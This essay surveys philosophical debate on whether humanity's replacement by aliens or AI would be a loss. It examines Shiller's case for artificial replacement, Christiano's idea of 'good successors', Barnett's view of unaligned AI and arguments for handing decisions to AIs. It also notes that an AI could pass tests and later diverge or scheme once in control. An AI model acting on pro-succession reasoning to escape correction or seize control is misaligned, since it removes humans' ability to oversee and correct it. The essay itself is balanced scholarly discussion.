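If moral realism is true, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Thoughtful aliens might then discover the same morality as thoughtful humans, just as they would discover the same prime numbers. This requires that careful thinkers can find the moral truth and that they will act on it. For example, if realism has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each of the other two conditions has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of agreement by this route is about 34 per cent.

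The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker than it looks. A creature that can't count its predators is more likely to be eaten, so evolution tends to correct mistakes about number. Evolution doesn't similarly tend to correct the mistaken belief that strangers' pain is unimportant, and may even favor it. If aliens did agree with us about morality, we would still need to work out whether they had recognized moral truths or merely evolved under the same pressures.

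If moral anti-realism is true, no such truths exist, and where reflection leads depends on where it starts. Aliens could still end up with values close to ours if evolution gave them similar starting points, or if every society needs similar rules to function. But shared rules about contracts and theft don't settle how to use a galaxy's resources. Anti-realism is therefore much more favourable to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who judge outcomes by what *we* would want.

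In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most people are unlikely to come to aim at what is really good, even after a great deal of reflection. They put more hope in bargains between people who want different things, though they warn that threats could spoil these. If humans probably won't converge with one another despite having the same kind of brain and a shared history, humans and aliens are even less likely to.

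That conclusion also makes it easier for aliens to match humanity. If only one human in ten would end up aiming at the good, how good our future is depends on what that tenth can obtain from the rest. They might give up their claims to nearby planets, which other people want for status or comfort, in return for distant galaxies that hardly anyone else cares about. An alien civilisation with the same small minority and equally good bargaining could do just as well. Whether aliens keep their promises and let minorities own anything might then matter more than what the average alien wants.

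### Control over the future

Riché defended his hypothesis in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate open to any user of the forum. One critic found the hypothesis implausible because we have some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. The critic also argued that the best futures are far better than middling ones, so the chance to steer towards them is valuable.

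Riché replied that he was comparing the expected value of human and alien civilisations, not our influence over them. Suppose each would be worth 10 if nobody tried to improve it, and human reformers can raise our future to 12. Aliens presumably have reformers too, and a fair estimate of their future has to include what those reformers achieve. If humans are typical, both futures are worth 12 and q is still 1. Counting only the human reformers would wrongly lower q to 10/12, or 0.83.

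Riché says that picking the unimproved value for the aliens seems arbitrary, but that the choice hardly matters while our efforts change the expected value by less than 1 per cent. It could matter a lot for someone with much more influence, such as a person choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. If that person knew they would choose unusually well, they would have good reason to think humanity's future would be better than an average alien one. Most of us are not in that position, and many people who thought they were have been wrong.

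### Whether expansion rewards the wrong values

Aliens would not replace us unless they expanded, and those who expanded fastest would take most of the resources. This might favour civilisations that care only about expansion. For example, two factions might start with equal holdings. One reinvests everything and doubles its holdings in each round of settlement, while the other spends some of its income on concerts and hospitals and grows by 80 per cent. After 50 rounds, the first has nearly 200 times as much as the second.

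Growth in space can't continue like that, because no civilisation can expand faster than light. A civilisation spreading at 50 per cent of the speed of light covers only about 6 per cent more volume in a given time than one spreading at 49 per cent. Expanding slightly faster therefore gives little advantage between civilisations that start far apart, but it could give a large one between factions that start from the same planet, since the faster faction would reach every new star first.

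A civilisation can also expand quickly without valuing expansion for its own sake. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has good reason to claim the stars first and create those people later. Competition removes those unwilling to wait or to leave home, but it has no obvious tendency to remove patient altruists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether Darwinian selection would eliminate future agents' concern for others, and conclude that a considerable part of that concern would probably survive.

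A single government, binding agreements or weapons that favour the defender could relieve the pressure within a civilisation, although it could return when civilisations from different planets meet. Humans who settled space would face the same pressure. It therefore lowers the value we should expect both from aliens and from our own future, and it lowers q only if aliens resist it less well than we would.

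### One species as evidence

Humans show that evolution can produce both sadists and a conscious species that cares about strangers, but we can't infer from humans alone how often it produces either.

Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* suggests that our combination of traits was a quirk, because only one of the millions of lineages since complex life appeared, some 600 million years ago, led to a technological civilisation. But the first species to build a civilisation tends to take over the planet, which would prevent a second from arising even if the combination was not a quirk. The long time before the first civilisation appeared is better evidence of a quirk. Earth does provide more than one example of some traits short of civilisation. Eyes evolved at least 40 times, and high intelligence is found in some birds and whales as well as in primates.

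For the traits that matter most here, we have only one example, humanity. Suppose we start by treating every possible share of civilisations that care about strangers, from none to all, as equally likely. Learning that one randomly chosen civilisation cares about strangers raises our average estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true share is below about 22 per cent. Even this small update requires a random choice, and we did not choose humanity at random. A species that cared only about its own kin would be unlikely to ask whether its replacement would be bad from an impartial standpoint. If only species that care about strangers ask this question, we learn almost nothing about how common such species are from finding that we are one, unless we accept the self-indication assumption and take our existence as evidence that species like us are numerous.

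Our cruelty to animals and to each other is somewhat better evidence about aliens than our kindness is, because a species might need to be kind to wonder about its successors, but it doesn't need to be cruel.

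## Artificial successors

In the plague case, the aliens' values come from their own history, and we can't influence them. In the machine case, we make our successors ourselves, so we could decide what they should want, test them before giving them any power, wait until we understood them better, or refuse to build them.

Machines built on Earth would start from the same place as our descendants and at about the same time, so they could use nearly all the resources humans would have used. With r close to 1, the fraction of future value lost is about 1 − q, which depends almost entirely on what the machines do with those resources. Soares ranks a misaligned AI below a random alien species, but machines that people deliberately designed as successors might do better than either, or better than us.

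Cook estimates that starting a century late would barely reduce the volume we could reach. The greater danger is that something else kills us first. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century, so the delay would have to make the future about a tenth better to be worthwhile.

People alive today would lose more from the delay, because advanced AI might make them rich and cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, people whose well-being grows with the logarithm of their consumption could reasonably accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the growth AI might bring. People should accept much less risk if extra consumption soon stops adding much to their well-being, unless AI would also lengthen their lives.

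### Making way for better lives

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should arrange our own extinction once we can make artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices and frailties.
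3. When it comes at a comparatively low cost to us, we should make later generations much better off, even if this changes who they are.
4. The same resources would support much better lives if they went to artificial beings instead of humans.
5. So we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to artificial beings.

He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. People would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this or it would merely be the decent thing to do.

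Shiller supports premise 1 by arguing that if neurons control what we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then we could build creatures that act as we do. We would have the same kind of reason to think them conscious as we have for animals, since their behaviour would be similar to ours and arise from similar processes. This argument is stronger for a machine modelled on the brain than for one trained to imitate human writing, which would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt we could ever know whether such creatures were conscious. But people whose only objection is this doubt would have to accept replacement if science ever showed that the creatures were conscious.

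Someone willing to gamble might replace humanity with machines before science had established whether the machines were conscious. Suppose the machines would produce five times as much value as humans if they were conscious and none if they weren't. Replacement would then have the higher expected value if the chance that they were conscious exceeded 20 per cent. Few people would accept an 80 per cent chance of leaving a universe without anything of value, and nobody would need to take that risk while it was still possible to wait and learn more.

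Premise 2 rests on the fact that evolution selected our ancestors for survival, not happiness. We age, want things we can't have, and are cruel to one another, and Shiller sees no reason to pass any of this on. But designers might not be able to give a mind the character they want, and they might want the wrong one. For example, a company that builds artificial workers has more reason to make them diligent than happy.

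The third premise is the main ethical one. Most people think it would be wrong to overheat the planet for our own gain, even though that choice would also affect who was born later, so the people who suffered would not otherwise have existed. Shiller argues that if the choice makes no particular person worse off, it must be wrong because it favors a future with less well-being over one with more. He concludes that we have just as much reason to choose the better future when doing so requires a sacrifice. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects will harm some people and benefit others, so we could hardly do anything if only the harms counted.

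Many people reject this symmetry. They think it is wrong to create miserable people but see no reason to create happy ones, since somebody who never exists can't miss anything. One opponent of replacement compares the preferences of merely possible beings to hypothetical votes, which nobody counts in an election. But on this view, it would be hard to say what was wrong with overheating the planet if the people on it had lives that were still worth living.

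One could also dispute the phrase "comparatively low cost". Shiller thinks that the last generation could live in comfort and that no weighty reason supports our wish for humans to continue. But on preference-satisfaction views, frustrating that wish would harm the billions of people who hold it, even if they can't justify it. That harm might still be small compared with the benefit to trillions of later beings.

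Some people object that a life without obstacles would be happy but meaningless. Shiller replies that artificial beings could have obstacles too, and that it would be a great coincidence if evolution had given us just the right number. He points out that we don't teach children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects that to be harder than starting afresh, because nobody designed the human body to be repaired, and he adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space.

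The last objection is that humans add to the variety of the world. He answers that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities anyway. That concession undermines the case for extinction. On a crowded Earth, humans take up land that others could use, but if our successors settle a galaxy of 100 billion stars, they lose almost nothing by leaving us the Sun. The argument therefore supports creating artificial beings with good lives and letting them have most of the stars, but it gives us hardly any reason to die out.

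### What makes a good successor

Premises 1 and 2 assume that we could build exactly the beings we wanted. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what to do if we couldn't. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He considers only what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, not what would happen to people on Earth.

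If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs a q of at least 0.9. The standard is higher if aliens would replace us. If r for the aliens is 0.84, Riché's best guess, and they do as well as humans, the gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.84, or 0.984. An unaligned AI would then have to be almost as good as an aligned one, because it would replace good aliens as well as us.

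A competent aligned AI is automatically a good successor, since humans who put it in charge keep control. For unaligned AIs that flourish on their own terms, Christiano guessed that we would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value we lose by building them, though he said that further thought could move this figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. At 25 per cent, the average unaligned AI is far from being a good successor. But if a quarter of them were as good as an aligned AI (q = 1) and the rest were worthless, the average would be the same, and anyone who could tell them apart could choose a good one. Christiano therefore thought that working out which AIs are good successors might be the most valuable question in moral philosophy.

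He distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning that it matters how we treat it, from whether its preferences would be good to satisfy, which people easily confuse. A dog is a moral patient, but nobody would want its preferences to decide the future of the galaxy. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* likewise compares AIs with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer. For the long-run future, an AI's preferences matter more than its own experiences. A single AI that suffered terribly but wanted to fill space with happy lives would be a far better successor than a contented one that wanted to fill it with paperclips.

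Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from caring about an AI's welfare to approving of whatever it chooses to do. Companies will be able to make AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, and people who doubt such AIs may look like monsters. He also recognises the opposite danger, that humans will mistreat AIs that deserve sympathy. He finds it as natural to compare AIs to our corporations as to our children, which is how optimists often think of them. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe in pursuit of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value.

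### A civilisation in a computer

Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He begins with the golden rule. If aliens could save us at some risk to themselves, we would want them to, so perhaps we should do the same for them. He would find this argument extremely compelling for an AI that came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did. Real AI systems come from a very different process, so he imagines one that comes from a process similar to ours.

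In this thought experiment, we simulate the Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We then show its members the real world and hand over control. Their minds run on computers, perhaps a thousand times as fast as ours, so they would soon overtake us. Building their own AI would also be safer for them than it is for us, because the AI would have a smaller speed advantage over them.

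Suppose a thousand civilisations face Christiano's gamble. If they all take it, about a hundred go extinct. If they all hand over to simulated civilisations instead, and the handovers go well, each gives up its own planet but civilisations like it get a start elsewhere, and none of the thousand futures is lost. But a selfish civilisation can keep its own planet and accept another from a generous one. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated people first and freeing only those who would do the same for others. Being generous to everyone isn't enough, because a civilisation that gives control to anyone who wants it will soon give it to the selfish. If only one in ten passes, finding a suitable one takes about ten times as much computing.

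The argument appeals most to people who think we should choose as if we were choosing for everyone in our position. But Christiano thinks it should also persuade a causal decision theorist, because we can't be sure that we are the ones running the test. If we are inside somebody else's simulation, being willing to free our own simulated civilisation may get us out.

Critics have pointed out several difficulties. A perfect simulation of a civilisation needs at least as much computing as that civilisation uses, including for any simulations it runs. So we could test only smaller civilisations perfectly and would have to predict what the others would do. Christiano replies that we could rerun history many times, place individuals in important situations and fake the results of their experiments. The simulated people might still guess that they were in a simulation and behave well until we let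 them out. And if simulated animals can feel pain, restarting evolution repeatedly would cause enormous suffering, one of the things Tomasik fears from advanced civilisations.

Christiano intends this to show that an AI could be a good successor without being aligned with us, not as a practical way to build AI. The argument is fairly convincing for anyone who grants that the simulated people would be like us. It helps much less in judging AI systems that were not evolved.

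Even if we knew how to build a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because it keeps our options open. Suppose a human future would be worth 0.6, and some new kind of machine is equally likely to create a future worth 1 or one worth nothing. Handing over control now has an expected value of 0.5. If we keep control, find out what the machines are like and hand over only if they are good, the expected value is 0.8.

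This assumes that people would act on what they learned. If they had only a one-in-five chance of handing over to machines they knew to be better, keeping control would be worth 0.64. That would still be better than handing over now, but not if the machines had a 70 per cent chance of being good. The case for keeping our options open is therefore weaker for those who doubt that humanity would use them well.

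### Machines with preferences of their own

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argued in 2024 that total utilitarians should be unsure whether unaligned AI would be worse than aligned AI. They give human preferences no special weight, so alignment matters to them only if it leads to more conscious beings who are doing well. Barnett considers reasons to expect this and finds them weak. He does think alignment clearly matters if we give special weight to people alive today or to the human species, since most humans strongly want to stay alive.

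He sees no strong reason to expect aligned AIs to be conscious more often than unaligned ones, since developers would train both in similar ways. Consciousness also may not be rare, since humans and octopuses both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. One critic replies that an animal has to think and learn with the same brain, while in AI training a separate process adjusts the network according to a score the network never receives. The critic gives roughly a 20 per cent chance that felt pleasure and pain solve a problem that only brains have.

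Barnett also doubts that humans would use their control to create many happy beings. Few humans are utilitarians. Apart from having children, we mostly create conscious creatures to eat them. We want to preserve wild nature, despite the suffering in it, and we seem to prefer small, rich populations to huge ones. AIs that had learned from human writing would know our moral concepts but might lack some of these other preferences, so they could be more utilitarian than we are.

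His critics answer that most of the future's value will come from the few who deliberately try to create good lives, rather than from ordinary consumption, because those few will get far more value from the same resources. Suppose humans spend 1 per cent of their resources this way and get 1,000 units of value from each unit of resources, but get only 1 unit of value from each unit of the rest. The 1 per cent then produces about 91 per cent of the total value. On the same assumptions, q would be 0.18 if AIs spent 0.1 per cent of their resources this way and 1.9 if they spent 2 per cent.

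Barnett replies that an AI's intense happiness is worth just as much if the AI creates it for selfish reasons. That is true, but selfish agents have little reason to create large numbers of other happy agents. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether humans or AIs would have the larger altruistic minority. A critic offers a simple model with a million possible values, of which humans hold a thousand, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the total. An AI with values picked at random gives it a millionth on average. Dividing the second share by the first gives a q of about 0.001 for a utilitarian.

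This model's result depends mostly on the assumption that the AI's values are chosen at random. If there were even a one-in-ten chance that learning from human writing would give the AI the same thousand values as us, q would rise to about 0.1. Barnett thinks the resemblance could be much closer. He also points out that the next generation of humans will have values we don't know, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, yet nobody regards our grandchildren's values as a random draw. The critic expects to have much more in common with those grandchildren than with an AI, because they will feel pleasure, pain and empathy for the same reasons we do.

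Barnett is right that a future isn't worse merely because its inhabitants want different things from us, but that doesn't mean q is probably near 1. If a small minority creates most of the value, q could easily be 0.1 or 10. We have little evidence about what that minority would be like among AIs, and only slightly better evidence for humans.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett favours bringing unaligned AIs into the legal system and giving them some control of the future, as we do with children. A reader who broadly agrees with him worries more about how the AIs would feel at work, where they would spend most of their time. Fear and stress might be useful to a clever mind, and a civilisation of frightened workers could have a negative q. However, aligned AIs might be just as frightened, so fear could lower the value of a future with either kind of AI.

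### People who would welcome successors

Some people want AI to succeed us. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, Vox, 2026) describes the event. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

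*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post from 5 October 2026 in which Elon Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though he doesn't say in the post what happens to humans afterwards.

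The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. But inevitability is no reason to welcome something, and even if some AI will succeed us, we might still influence which one. Shapiro (2026), who once believed the case for succession, sets it out in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He finds nothing physically special about humans and no engineering reason why we must always be superior to machines. This is a good reason to think that machines could surpass us, but we need a further argument, such as Shiller's, to show that we should make way for them.

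Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such ideas may spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable is a relief. That might explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

Some people who hope for a posthuman future don't want AI to inherit it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to computers. They care about how the transition happens as well as who exists at the end of it.

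An opponent of succession defended a similar view in a much-discussed 2025 post. The author would not sterilise or kill members of their family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and feels the same about humanity. They accept very gradual change, provided each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as they think happened in our descent from apes. They contrast this with a case in which apes farmed llamas for meat until the llamas became wise and good, and the llamas then peacefully sterilised the apes and took over the planet.

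The author would even accept descendants who had evolved inside a fast and accurate simulation, as long as every generation in between had lived a full life. They object to a break in the line of descent, not to machinery as such. One reader replied that people's approval can change. His younger self would have been horrified by the person he became, and fought the changes for months, but he now endorses them. Requiring every generation to approve in advance might rule out changes that everyone would later be glad of, but if later approval were enough, we could justify almost any change by making successors who approved of it.

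### Handing over decisions

Humanity can lose control of its future without dying out. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that we should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. They could be more virtuous than we are, because evolution limited our compassion and nothing comparable limits theirs. They could also be smarter, and fast enough to deal with crises that we can't keep up with. They should be willing to revise their values through moral argument, since AIs that preserved the values of today's humans would also preserve our mistakes.

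The case rests on bold estimates. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that an unguided future would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. Reflective AIs would probably follow the correct theory if there are moral truths and the compromise if there aren't, while humans would probably drift into the unguided future. On these figures, handing the future to AIs could make it more than a hundred times as good. Even a 2 per cent chance that the AIs find and follow the correct theory would then be worth more than a human future, ignoring the risk that they do something terrible.

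Under the compromise, the AI would decide as a parliament would if its seats were divided according to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would become total utilitarians, they would get half the seats. Humans could in principle set this up themselves with advice from AIs. Bentham's Bulldog expects that they won't, because people rarely consult moral philosophers now and often do things they believe are wrong. But if the bargains that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for are likely, the human future is much better than an unguided one, and handing over to the AI has less benefit.

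Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have coherent preferences and won't lock in their present values. They should also be vastly more intelligent than humans and have done well at lesser tasks, such as running a company. But an AI that is free to revise its values could pass every test and later reason its way to values its testers would never have accepted. That might be moral progress or a disaster, and the testers could not tell in advance which it would be.

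Humans could keep the nearby resources and leave the distant ones to whatever is most valuable, which would protect people who don't want an alien future. One proposal would reserve everything within a billion light years for ordinary human values. If we can reach about ten billion light years, that is a thousandth of the volume. This division would settle disputes about how people want to live themselves, but not about what should happen to others. For example, someone who objects to factory farming would still object to it in one galaxy even if everyone in another galaxy were vegan.

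By late 2026 critics were calling this position "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing over control. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supported it. Some people support it out of resignation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule us permanently, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed and feared that we might all die otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but thinks that the proposed alternatives, other than not building superintelligence, are either worse or unstable.

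### Whether training can produce good values

Some people think current AI systems show that developers can give a machine good values. Bentham's Bulldog calls today's AIs "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", and would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Barnett points out that developers are under strong pressure to make AIs act kindly, and is not persuaded that such AIs are probably alien underneath. One of his critics replies that an AI with inhuman kindness would be very different from us.

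These are impressions of how AIs behave, and a model that had only learned to please people would seem much the same as one that cared about them. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that current AIs lack consistent and stable preferences, which makes it hard to say what values they have. Their good behavior is therefore weak support for Shiller's assumption that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices.

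Even careful tests measure only how models behave in situations that researchers can set up and score. A successor would face choices unlike any in those tests, such as how many minds to create and what those minds should feel, and it might keep revising its values for millions of years. Good behaviour in a test also does not show whether a model is conscious. Although researchers can correct a model that fails a test today, nobody could correct a successor once it had taken control.

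## Whether siding with humans is a prejudice

The argument that the loss would be small if our successors were like-minded depends on Premise 1, that we should judge the value of the future impartially. But many people think we are entitled to care more about our own kind.

Siding with humans could mean thinking that humans are allowed to favour humans, that they ought to, or that a world with humans in it is better. Only the last conflicts with premise 1. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes two strangers drowning on one side of a pier and your brother drowning on the other, when you have time to reach only one side. Common sense allows you to save your brother, and some people would say you ought to. But two deaths are worse than one, and a passer-by who knew none of them should save the two. Favouring humans might work the same way. We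 could have a right to fight off successors who would use the stars as well as we would, even if their victory would destroy little of the future's value.

### No view from the cosmos

The best-known defence of favouring humans is *The Human Prejudice* (2008), a lecture the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave late in life. He begins with Renaissance writers, nearly all of whom assumed that human beings matter to the universe to some definite degree. Some thought we were the most perfect things in creation, while Luther thought we were hideously fallen but that our fall was a central concern of God's. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell kept the same assumption when he wrote about how tiny the Earth is in a pitiless universe. Russell gave humanity a very low score on a cosmic scale. Williams thinks there is no such scale, and that human lives are important to us but neither important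 nor unimportant to the universe.

Some critics say that people who favour humans must believe that humans matter more in absolute terms. Williams answers that they need only believe that humans matter more to us. Other critics say that this is no reason to favour humans, just as "because he's white" is no reason to give someone a job. They call the preference speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism.

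Williams replies that racists have rarely treated race as a sufficient reason. They either discriminate without explanation or, when pressed for one, make false claims about other people's intelligence or character. But "It's a human being" does seem to work as a reason by itself. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help without asking what abilities they have. We could mention that humans have language and science, but it is hard to see why that should settle which animals we may eat. Someone might say it is simply better that language and science should flourish, but insects are wonderful too, and this claim appeals to the cosmic scale again.

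He admits that, despite this contrast, favouring humans could still be a prejudice, just a deeper one. But he also asks Singer, who wants us to look at each individual's self-awareness, rationality and capacity to suffer, why those properties matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again depends on the idea of cosmic importance.

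This works well against anyone who thinks impartiality gets its authority from outside human life. It is weaker against premise 1, which could itself express a human value. That is roughly how Soares sees his own concern for all sentient beings, and Williams himself says that extending our sympathies to other groups and to animals is "already a human disposition". Without a cosmic scale, loyalty and impartiality have the same kind of foundation, and we have to decide how much weight to give each. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but thinks Williams has no real argument against someone who values rationality rather than humanity, and can only point out that such a person's values have no firmer basis than his own.

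### An observer who feels everything

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer, who knows everything and cares about everyone equally. Williams argues that for any of us, feeling every creature's suffering as vividly as our own, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if they could. He concludes that we stay sane only because we cannot care equally about all suffering, and that this inability is not a bias we should correct.

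Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that this observer notices only suffering. An observer who also felt the world's happiness might well want the world to continue. Grau suspects that Williams simplified the observer on purpose and that his point still holds. He compares the case to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau suggests that someone who really felt the child's pain would find little consolation in everybody else's joy.

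If Grau is right, then from the impartial standpoint an empty universe is better, and successors with values like ours would be bad because they would continue the suffering. But Premise 1 requires only that we give interests equal weight, and we can do that without feeling them all. A nurse deciding which of forty casualties to treat first doesn't need to share their pain, and would probably do the job worse if she did.

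### The visitors from space

Williams ends with aliens who come to Earth. If they want to destroy us, he thinks the ethical question is easy and we should defend ourselves. He then imagines kindly aliens whose faces seem to seethe with worms and who want to live closely with us. A third group is good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and has much more experience than we do at running peaceful societies. These aliens have learnt that too much loyalty to one's own species makes a society unstable, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture.

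Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compares to Basque separatists' loyalty to their culture. He thinks we rely on this idea all the time but rarely have to state it, because no other animal can appeal to its own species in reply.

The collaborators appeal to principles that they share with the aliens. Those principles might not support the collaborators, since the two species could be too different to live together and might do better with a non-aggression pact. But if the species are going to live together, and human prejudices do lead to instability and injustice, Williams grants that the collaborators are right. He then changes the case so that the aliens, who know our history well, decide that our prejudices are beyond reform and that our region of space can improve only if they remove us. A collaborator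 who objects can't be sure the objection isn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched to imagine that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing our species. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

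The economist Tyler Cowen pressed Peter Singer on this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). Cowen described aliens who might do away with us and would be happier on Earth than we are, and doubted that he knew any utilitarian who would fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer said. He first assumed that the aliens were wise and gave full weight to human interests. Cowen then dropped the assumption that they were wise and supposed only that they were happier, with less stress and depression. Singer still sided with them, because he thought their interests would coincide with the general good.

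Cowen accused Singer of "selling out your fellow humans". Singer answered that he owed his species no particular loyalty. People can support a football team without thinking it deserves to win, he said, but in this case everything is at stake. When Cowen asked what he would do if no common measure of happiness existed between humans and aliens, Singer said that he might not know. This is a significant concession, because q is a ratio of values and can't be calculated without such a measure. An impartial judge then couldn't say whether the aliens would use our resources better or worse than we would.

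Cowen also argued that nobody can escape partiality completely. He described a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth as happy as ours and a 49 per cent chance of destroying ours. Each round raises expected value by 2 per cent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 0.1 per cent. Cowen took our reluctance to play as a sign of loyalty to our own Earth. Singer found the gamble baffling but denied that loyalty was the reason. He seems to be right, since an impartial alien would find it just as baffling.

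### Killing and species

Cowen did not say how much happier the aliens would be, but on a strict total view even a small gain favours the swap. Suppose a woman has 40 good years left, worth one unit of well-being each, and killing her would let an alien who is 1 per cent happier live those years in her place. The killing would raise total well-being by 0.4 units. Almost everyone would call it murder, and they would say the same if the newcomer were a slightly happier human. So we can object to the swap because people have a claim not to be killed, without any loyalty to our own species.

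This also offers a way out of Williams's question. Someone can judge outcomes impartially and still think that nobody may bring about the better outcome by murder. Grau asks whether a believer in universal moral principles can justify resisting the aliens without favouring humans. A right to life shared by humans and aliens would justify resistance. Savulescu instead argues that self-interest can make it rational to resist even when morality requires us to give way, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau complains, with some justification, that this changes the subject. Savulescu also concedes that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line.

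Singer can't appeal to a basic right to life, because he thinks consequences determine what is right. But he can still be cautious. He told Cowen that people who aren't confident in their calculations should often follow generally accepted rules, and that he would side with the aliens only if their calculations were right, which a human who met them would have great difficulty checking.

### Whether being human is a reason

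*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) treats Savulescu's attack on Williams as the most thorough. Savulescu points out that racists could treat race as Williams treats humanity, as a basic reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how prejudices like racism have usually worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading, but it concedes Savulescu's main point. Racism that offered no justification would be no better than racism that did, so loyalty to humans can't be acceptable just because it offers none.

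Savulescu also argues that what we really value is personhood, meaning capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. We sometimes remove feeding tubes from people who will never regain consciousness. He finds it much less plausible that we would do everything we could to rescue the people in Williams's burning building if they were all permanently unconscious.

Other habits of ours support Williams. We do not eat our dead, although a corpse has no thoughts or interests. Grau takes this example from Diamond (1978), *Eating meat and eating people*, who argued that a common defence of animal rights confuses our relations with one another and our relations with animals. She did not mean to excuse cruelty, and she went on to explain what can still be said on the animals' side. If she is right, "human" is part of how we understand what we owe one another, and we can't replace it with a list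 of mental abilities. This shows that the idea is deeply rooted in our lives, but not how much weight we should give it against the interests of an alien who can think and suffer as we do.

Another objection is that species boundaries are arbitrary, because they depend on who can interbreed or on the structure of chromosomes. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon, and says we probably wouldn't care much. Grau agrees, but says this is because our everyday idea of a human being is older than the science of biology and would cover our silicon neighbours too.

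That answer makes loyalty harder to use as an argument against artificial successors. If people made of silicon can be human because they live as human beings among us, machines that grew up in our families might eventually count as human too. The aliens in the plague case would have a weaker claim to be human, however much they resembled us, because they never shared our life.

### How much the tie can justify

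Pugh and colleagues, including Savulescu, test loyalty to humans with two more fire cases. In one, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. They think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the other, the human also has the capacities of a person, and they find it plausible that you may choose the human. This might be justified because humans, and only humans, share the history in which we developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. Belonging to the same species wouldn't be enough in itself.

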